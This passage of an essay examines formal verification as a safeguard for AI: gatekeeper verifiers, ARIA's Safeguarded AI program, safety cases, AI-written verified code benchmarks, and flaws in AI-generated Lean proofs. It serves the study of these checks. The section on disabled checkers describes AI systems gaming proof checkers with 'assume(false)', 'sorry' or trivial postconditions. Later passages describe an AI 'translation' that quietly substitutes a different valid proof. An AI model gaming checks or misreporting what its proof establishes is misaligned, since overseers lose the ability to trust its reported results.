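The book's claim about judgment is harder to assess. AI systems have become far more capable since 2019, but Smith's claim was about commitment to the world, and a good test score doesn't show whether a system has that. His view suggests asking of any monitor what happens if the problem involves something it can't represent. A cautious backup such as braking helps because it is often safe even when nobody knows what is wrong. Some systems have no such backup. An aircraft can't stop in midair, and a missile defense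 that shut down whenever it couldn't interpret its inputs would be easy to defeat.

### The Safeguarded AI program

A British government program called Safeguarded AI was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, started it at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system like the car's verifier that lets a proposal through only after checking it.

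The program changed course in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had advanced faster than expected, so it made less sense to train specialized ones to use the program's tools. Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, took over as director. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says that the program moved £18 million from training AI systems to software for writing and checking mathematical models, specifications and proofs, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with computer security, and is due to end in 2027.

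This brings the program closer to the kind of work that had already succeeded. Ammann cites an American military project in which hired testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that carried a crew, and the verified components, including seL4, withstood them. A kernel's specification describes events inside a computer, where a world model can be fairly complete. The program still aims to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, but it has not yet shown that anyone can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system in those areas.

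Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine with care. The program is therefore funding tools to find hidden assumptions and cases where a specification permits something its author would reject. In fields such as climate science and epidemiology, she suggests, verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness, which is close to the change of name that Smith wanted in 1985.

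In another contest in 2026, described by Ladner and colleagues, researchers outside the program applied four tools to twelve problems, each involving a small system in which a network controls a machine. Equations describing how each machine moves served as a small world model. Even with systems this simple, a proof can easily fail to cover the real machine. To simplify the drone problem, the researchers replaced the flight equations with a small network trained to imitate them. A tool that proves the controller stable therefore proves it for the imitation. To extend the proof to a real drone in the wind, someone would have to bound the difference between the imitation and the equations, and then between the equations and the drone.

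### The incompleteness result of 2026

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that no fixed verifier can certify all the behavior that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. This proposed limit does not depend on a model of the world.

Hasan's argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of digits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. For most strings of a million random digits, no program much shorter than the string can print it. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy as one string x. He writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy" and K(x) for the complexity of x.

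He then shows that, for large enough n, a verifier that proves only true statements cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose it could prove one with n equal to a million. Someone could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs, stops at the first one that establishes such a statement, and prints the x it mentions. This program might be a few thousand digits long. Since it would produce x, the complexity of x would be at most a few thousand, which contradicts the proof that it is more than a million.

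The argument is sound, but it doesn't support Hasan's larger claim. It shows that a verifier can't prove both that a string complies and that it is highly complex, but a verifier can certify compliance without proving complexity. For example, a policy might require a car's speed to stay below 30. The string contains a speed and a camera image, which may have no short description. However complex the image is, a verifier can certify every compliant case by reading the speed and comparing it with 30.

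Some other policies do have a limit of this kind. One is the policy that a program must never stop running. If a verifier could prove this for every program that never stops, we could find out whether any given program stops by running it while the verifier searched for a proof that it doesn't. Eventually either the program would stop or the verifier would find a proof. Turing showed in 1936 that no method can settle this question for all programs, so no such verifier exists.

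Incompleteness means that some safe systems have no proof, so a cautious authority would reject them. A more powerful verifier may help, and engineers can largely avoid the problem by designing systems to be easy to verify, as the builders of seL4 did. Smith's problem is instead that a system with a valid proof can still cause harm if the proof relied on a false assumption about the world, and no verifier helps with that.

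Hasan recommends that every output come with its own proof of compliance. That may be good practice, but it would not avoid the limit he claims, because nobody could attach a proof to a compliant output that had none.

### Safety cases

A proof covers only part of what makes a system safe, so someone has to combine it with other kinds of evidence. Engineers in nuclear power and other dangerous industries do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide the main claim into smaller claims and support each one. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a positive safety case with quantified guarantees, based on theory, testing or both. Part of a safety case for the car might look like this.

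| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The verifier never lets the car go on if it might be unable to stop in time | Proof, relative to the world model |
| The brakes slow the car by at least 5 meters a second every second | Tests on different roads, maintenance records |
| The sensors detect anyone within 44 meters | Trials in traffic, with proofs of local robustness for some images |
| The monitor notices when the road is too slippery | Tests on wet and icy surfaces |
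| The car runs the software that the proof is about | Inspection, electronic signatures |

The first claim may be practically certain while the third is not, and the main claim can't be stronger than the weakest claim it needs. If the sensors miss one pedestrian in 1,000, a better proof of the first claim won't make the car much safer. Readers can see this imbalance in a safety case, but not if they are only told that the car is "verified". The people who write a safety case may still miss a claim it needs. If they forgot about ice, they would leave out the fourth row, and the rest of the table would look just as convincing.

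The evidence for the unproved claims also needs careful scrutiny. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a car has driven a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. That inference is rather generous, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of covering the first million without a failure. Testers would need about 3 million failure-free miles to rule out such a rate with 95 percent confidence, and about 3 billion to show that the rate is below one in a billion miles.

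The paper adds that even a long test record is evidence only about similar conditions. As people get used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the test miles would then be a poor guide to how the cars will perform.

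## Programs and proofs written by AI

The most practical objection to program verification has always been the amount of work it takes. The proof of seL4 took about 25 person-years, and somebody has to repair such a proof whenever the program changes. If an AI system writes a program together with a proof that a machine can check, this objection becomes much weaker. Machine checking had already weakened the 1979 complaint that nobody would read proofs of programs.

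Smith's argument is just as strong when AI writes the proof, since it doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a proof checker such as Lean also needs to be more reliable. A mathematician might use Lean for years without finding a flaw in it, while someone who runs an AI system thousands of times and keeps the first proof Lean accepts is in effect searching for flaws in Lean as well as for valid proofs.

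### From specification to accepted program

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines "vericoding" as having AI write verified programs from formal specifications. It contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and gets code that may contain bugs.

1. A person or an AI system writes a formal specification.
2. An AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. It may change the program to make the proof easier.
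3. A script looks for known ways of bypassing the checker.
4. The checker accepts the result or returns error messages, and the AI system tries again. Most tasks allowed five attempts.

One task is to add two whole numbers written as lists of binary digits, with the units first, so that [1, 0, 1] is 5 and [1, 1] is 3. The specification requires that the output contain only 0s and 1s if both inputs do, and that its value be the sum of the inputs' values. Given 5 and 3, a program may return 8 as either [0, 0, 0, 1] or [0, 0, 0, 1, 0], since the specification doesn't forbid extra zeros at the end.

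The tasks use Dafny, Lean and Verus, which is for Rust programs. Dafny and Verus look for most of the proof automatically and need only hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the AI system has to guide the proof itself.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine AI systems in 2025, without training any of them for the purpose.

| Language | Tasks | Best single system | At least one of the nine |
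|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |

The paper's headline figures, in the last column, are higher than anyone would get from one system. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its programs use fixed-size integers, so a proof must also rule out overflow. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Lean's rate is low because the models were trained on mathematical theorems in Lean instead of programs.

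They also report that success at an easier task, completing the proofs of existing Dafny programs, rose in little more than a year from 68 percent for one system to 96 percent for several systems combined. The best single system reached 89 percent, which is still a large improvement.

In an earlier test, AI systems had the most trouble with proofs. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, gave the systems 189 Lean tasks described in ordinary language and scored the program, the specification and the proof separately. OpenAI's o3 wrote a correct program for 72.6 percent of the tasks and a good specification for 52.3 percent, but it proved a given program correct only 4.9 percent of the time. A system specialized in proofs succeeded 11.2 percent of the time in one attempt. When systems could use Lean's error messages to revise their proofs for up to 64 rounds, the best rate was 20.1 percent.

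*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presented 161 Lean problems with specifications written by people. In the original test, the AI had to write its own specification, prove it equivalent to the hidden reference specification, write a program and prove that the program met the reference. The best systems completed all four steps for one problem. AI-written proofs improved quickly after that.

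A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* with three newer AI systems that could search Lean's libraries and run the checker as they worked. Under the original rules, the best system completed 59 problems. Defects in the benchmark caused most of the failures. When Sosso and colleagues set aside problems with faulty reference specifications or other defects, GPT-5.4 wrote a program and an accepted proof for 72 of the remaining 78.

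The nine systems in the vericoding study had between them managed this for only 8 percent of CLEVER's 161 specifications. Some of the improvement comes from better tools and more time. The AI systems may also have seen solutions in training, because the problems come from a public collection of Python exercises dating from 2021. Even so, proving that a short function meets its specification is no longer the bottleneck it was in 2025.

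These programs are far smaller than an operating system kernel. The vericoding tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines, and most of CLEVER's problems ask for a single function. Sosso and colleagues recommend moving to programs with many functions. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) moves in this direction with Dalek Bench, which tests whether AI can complete or repair Lean proofs within an existing project.

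### Trivial programs and disabled checkers

An AI system can get a result accepted without solving the problem. In Verus, it can insert the line "assume(false)". Anything follows from a false statement, so the rest of the proof succeeds whatever the program does. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. An AI system might also replace the specification's postcondition with "true", which every program satisfies.

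A script can block these tricks fairly easily by searching for the forbidden words and preventing changes to the specification. Bursuc and colleagues also expected an AI system to hide the specification from the checker by opening a comment in one part of the file and closing it in another, but none did.

No script can block a valid proof that a useless program meets a weak specification. Smith's factoring program could return 1 and C for this reason, and the same thing now happens without a careless programmer. When Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of the accepted Dafny programs, they found trivial solutions wherever the specification was weak, and rightly did not count them as cheating. Nothing in the procedure favors the program people wanted, and it probably favors the trivial one, since shorter solutions passed more often.

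The sample included five accepted results for each language and source of problems. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor AI translations of specifications in another language. So roughly a quarter of the accepted programs came with a proof of something other than what the original author intended. The sample was small, but this error rate is much more worrying than the chance of a flaw in the checker.

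### How often specifications are wrong

CLEVER's makers had tried to exclude specifications that allow empty solutions. Sosso and colleagues still judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications faulty, and CLEVER's makers reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

In 48 of the 80, the fault was in how someone had written the idea in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list. The author means that if the list is not empty, the answer is its largest member, but writes that the list is not empty *and* the answer is its largest member. No answer satisfies this for an empty list, so any attempt to prove the program correct will fail.

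Other faults let a proof succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced accepted proofs for 104 of CLEVER's problems, but 34 were about faulty references and so did not establish that the programs were right, though they may have been.

The AI systems made fewer mistakes in specifications they wrote themselves, at least by their own account.

| Specifications | Found wrong or weak | Who or what judged them |
|---|---|---|
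| CLEVER's references, written by people | 80 of 161 | AI systems; CLEVER's makers agreed |
| Written by Opus 4.6 from a description alone | 10 of 161 | Opus 4.6, with inspection by researchers |
| Written by Opus 4.6 with guidance and examples | 2 of 161 | The same |
| Written by o3 for VERINA | About 48% not confirmed as good | Proofs and tests against a reference |
| Behind accepted vericoding results, many translated by AI | About 24% | People reading a sample |

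The low figures for Opus 4.6 warrant some caution, because a system that misreads a description may misread it the same way when judging its own work. The researchers inspected its reasoning and found it reliable, but CLEVER's makers reviewed only the faults that Opus 4.6 had reported in their references. Most of the mistakes it reported in its own work were missing requirements, the kind least likely to make a proof fail.

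In 13 more problems, the reference and the AI's specification were both reasonable readings of the same description. They usually differed over how to handle unusual inputs, such as a value outside the normal range. When Opus 4.6 then tried to list every reasonable reading of 105 problems, only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote matched the reference. A better prover can't settle such cases, because somebody has to decide what the program is for.

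### Ways to check a specification

The simplest check is to test the specification itself on examples, including outputs it should reject. Ye and colleagues did this for every task in VERINA. In one task, the program must remove the item at position 2, counting from zero, from the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], so the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The specification has three requirements, and for each there is a wrong answer that violates only that requirement.

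| Requirement | Answer to reject |
|---|---|
| The result is one item shorter | [1, 2, 4] |
| Items before the position stay the same | [2, 2, 4, 5] |
| Later items move one place to the left | [1, 2, 4, 4] |

If the author had forgotten the length requirement, the specification would accept [1, 2, 4], and the test would expose the omission. A typical VERINA task has 12 incorrect examples like this one and five correct ones. Such examples can reveal that a specification for the factoring problem accepts 1 and 14, but only if someone thinks to include that answer.

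A proof about the specification can cover every input at once. For the binary addition task, one could try to prove that the specification permits only one output for each pair of inputs. The attempt would fail because the specification permits two ways of writing 8. The author could then decide whether extra zeros matter. One could also try to prove that every allowed input has at least one acceptable output, which would catch the "P and Q" mistake.

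In the CLEVER audit, the most effective way to find faulty reference specifications was to compare them with specifications an AI had written separately. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty references, and this comparison exposed most of the rest. Sosso and colleagues also cite an earlier study that generated test inputs automatically and flagged only 18 of the 161 problems.

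The comparison has its own weaknesses. A few AI-written specifications matched a faulty reference because they contained the same error. CLEVER's definition of a match also has a loophole. It requires a proof that any program meets one specification if and only if it meets the other. If no program can meet either specification, the two count as a match even when they have nothing else in common. Opus 4.6 proved two matches of this sort. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a program that meets each specification, which would close the loophole.

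VERINA and CLEVER can score an AI's specification because they have an existing one to compare it with. Someone who wants new software usually has no such specification, and may ask an AI system for one to avoid writing it. A second AI system can supply another version, but a person still has to judge the differences. None of these tasks involves assumptions about the world outside the program, such as how radar echoes behave, and those assumptions need separate checks.

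### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians faced the same difficulty on a large scale when, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that an unreleased AI system had written. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from a test in which OpenAI gave the system about 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results had a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

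The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Proof checkers are good at catching sign errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable. He is concerned about the proofs that lack a Lean check, which are more than half of the total, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

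For the others, a reader still has to find out what Lean checked. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the most prominent families and recorded 19 as having their main result in Lean. Xie based that count on labels and inspection, and did not run any of the Lean code. OpenAI's own catalog of the Lean versions listed their review status as "unchecked".

*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a valid Lean proof whose statement differs from that of the manuscript, HyperbolicObstruction. The manuscript requires a geometric object to be two-dimensional, but the Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

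The effect of such an omission depends on where the requirement belongs in the theorem. Dropping "two-dimensional" from a claim that all two-dimensional objects of some kind have a property makes the claim stronger, so a proof of the new claim also proves the original. Dropping it from a claim that a two-dimensional object with the property exists makes the claim weaker. Lean might then accept a proof about a three-dimensional object, which would leave the original question open.

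Qiu and colleagues also describe a mistake that made a theorem nearly empty in FormalSLT, a Lean project on statistical learning theory. The theorem was meant to cover something like a series of fair bets, in which a player's average gain is zero given everything known beforehand. The Lean version also required the result of each bet to be known beforehand. If the result is already known, the average gain is that result, so the result must be zero. The theorem therefore covered only players who never win or lose anything. Its proof could still be valid, because the mistake was in the theorem's statement, which the developers later corrected.

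A reader can't always find such mistakes in the theorem's own text, because its terms may be defined elsewhere in the project, in definitions that rely on further definitions. For the main theorem of one project on Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, there are 227 of these items. A tool reduced the number that a person needs to read to 14. Pollack's advice to skip the proof and read the statement is still good, but it can take time because the reader also has to check the definitions.

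AI can help with the comparison. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 cases from 18 Lean projects and asked six AI systems whether the Lean statement matched the mathematics. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7 percent of the time, so it misjudged about 34 cases. Even that may be flattering. Another OpenAI system, GPT-6 Astra, had supplied the first set of answers, and a person decided only the cases it found uncertain. (In 110 of the 197 cases the statement did not match, but the researchers had looked for projects' past corrections, so this is not the usual error rate.)

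### A checked proof beside a written one

The written proof may be wrong even when the Lean statement is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof and asked it to put the proof into Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1.

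The AI system returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1, so the theorem follows. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the proof OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. To control a certain function and its first m derivatives, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version uses m + 5. The Lean version therefore proves less at that step and doesn't confirm the written estimate. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does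 contain a solution, and OpenAI says its AI systems may have found two different proofs.

They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. As with Hasan's result, this limit applies to handling every possible text, so people can still compare a particular manuscript with its Lean version.

The mismatch matters more in mathematics than in software. Mathematicians want an argument they can learn from, and a Lean proof of something else doesn't show whether the written argument is valid. People who rely on a verified program don't need a readable account of its proof. But if the AI system also wrote a plain-language summary of the specification, a customer might approve the summary while the proof was about something else.
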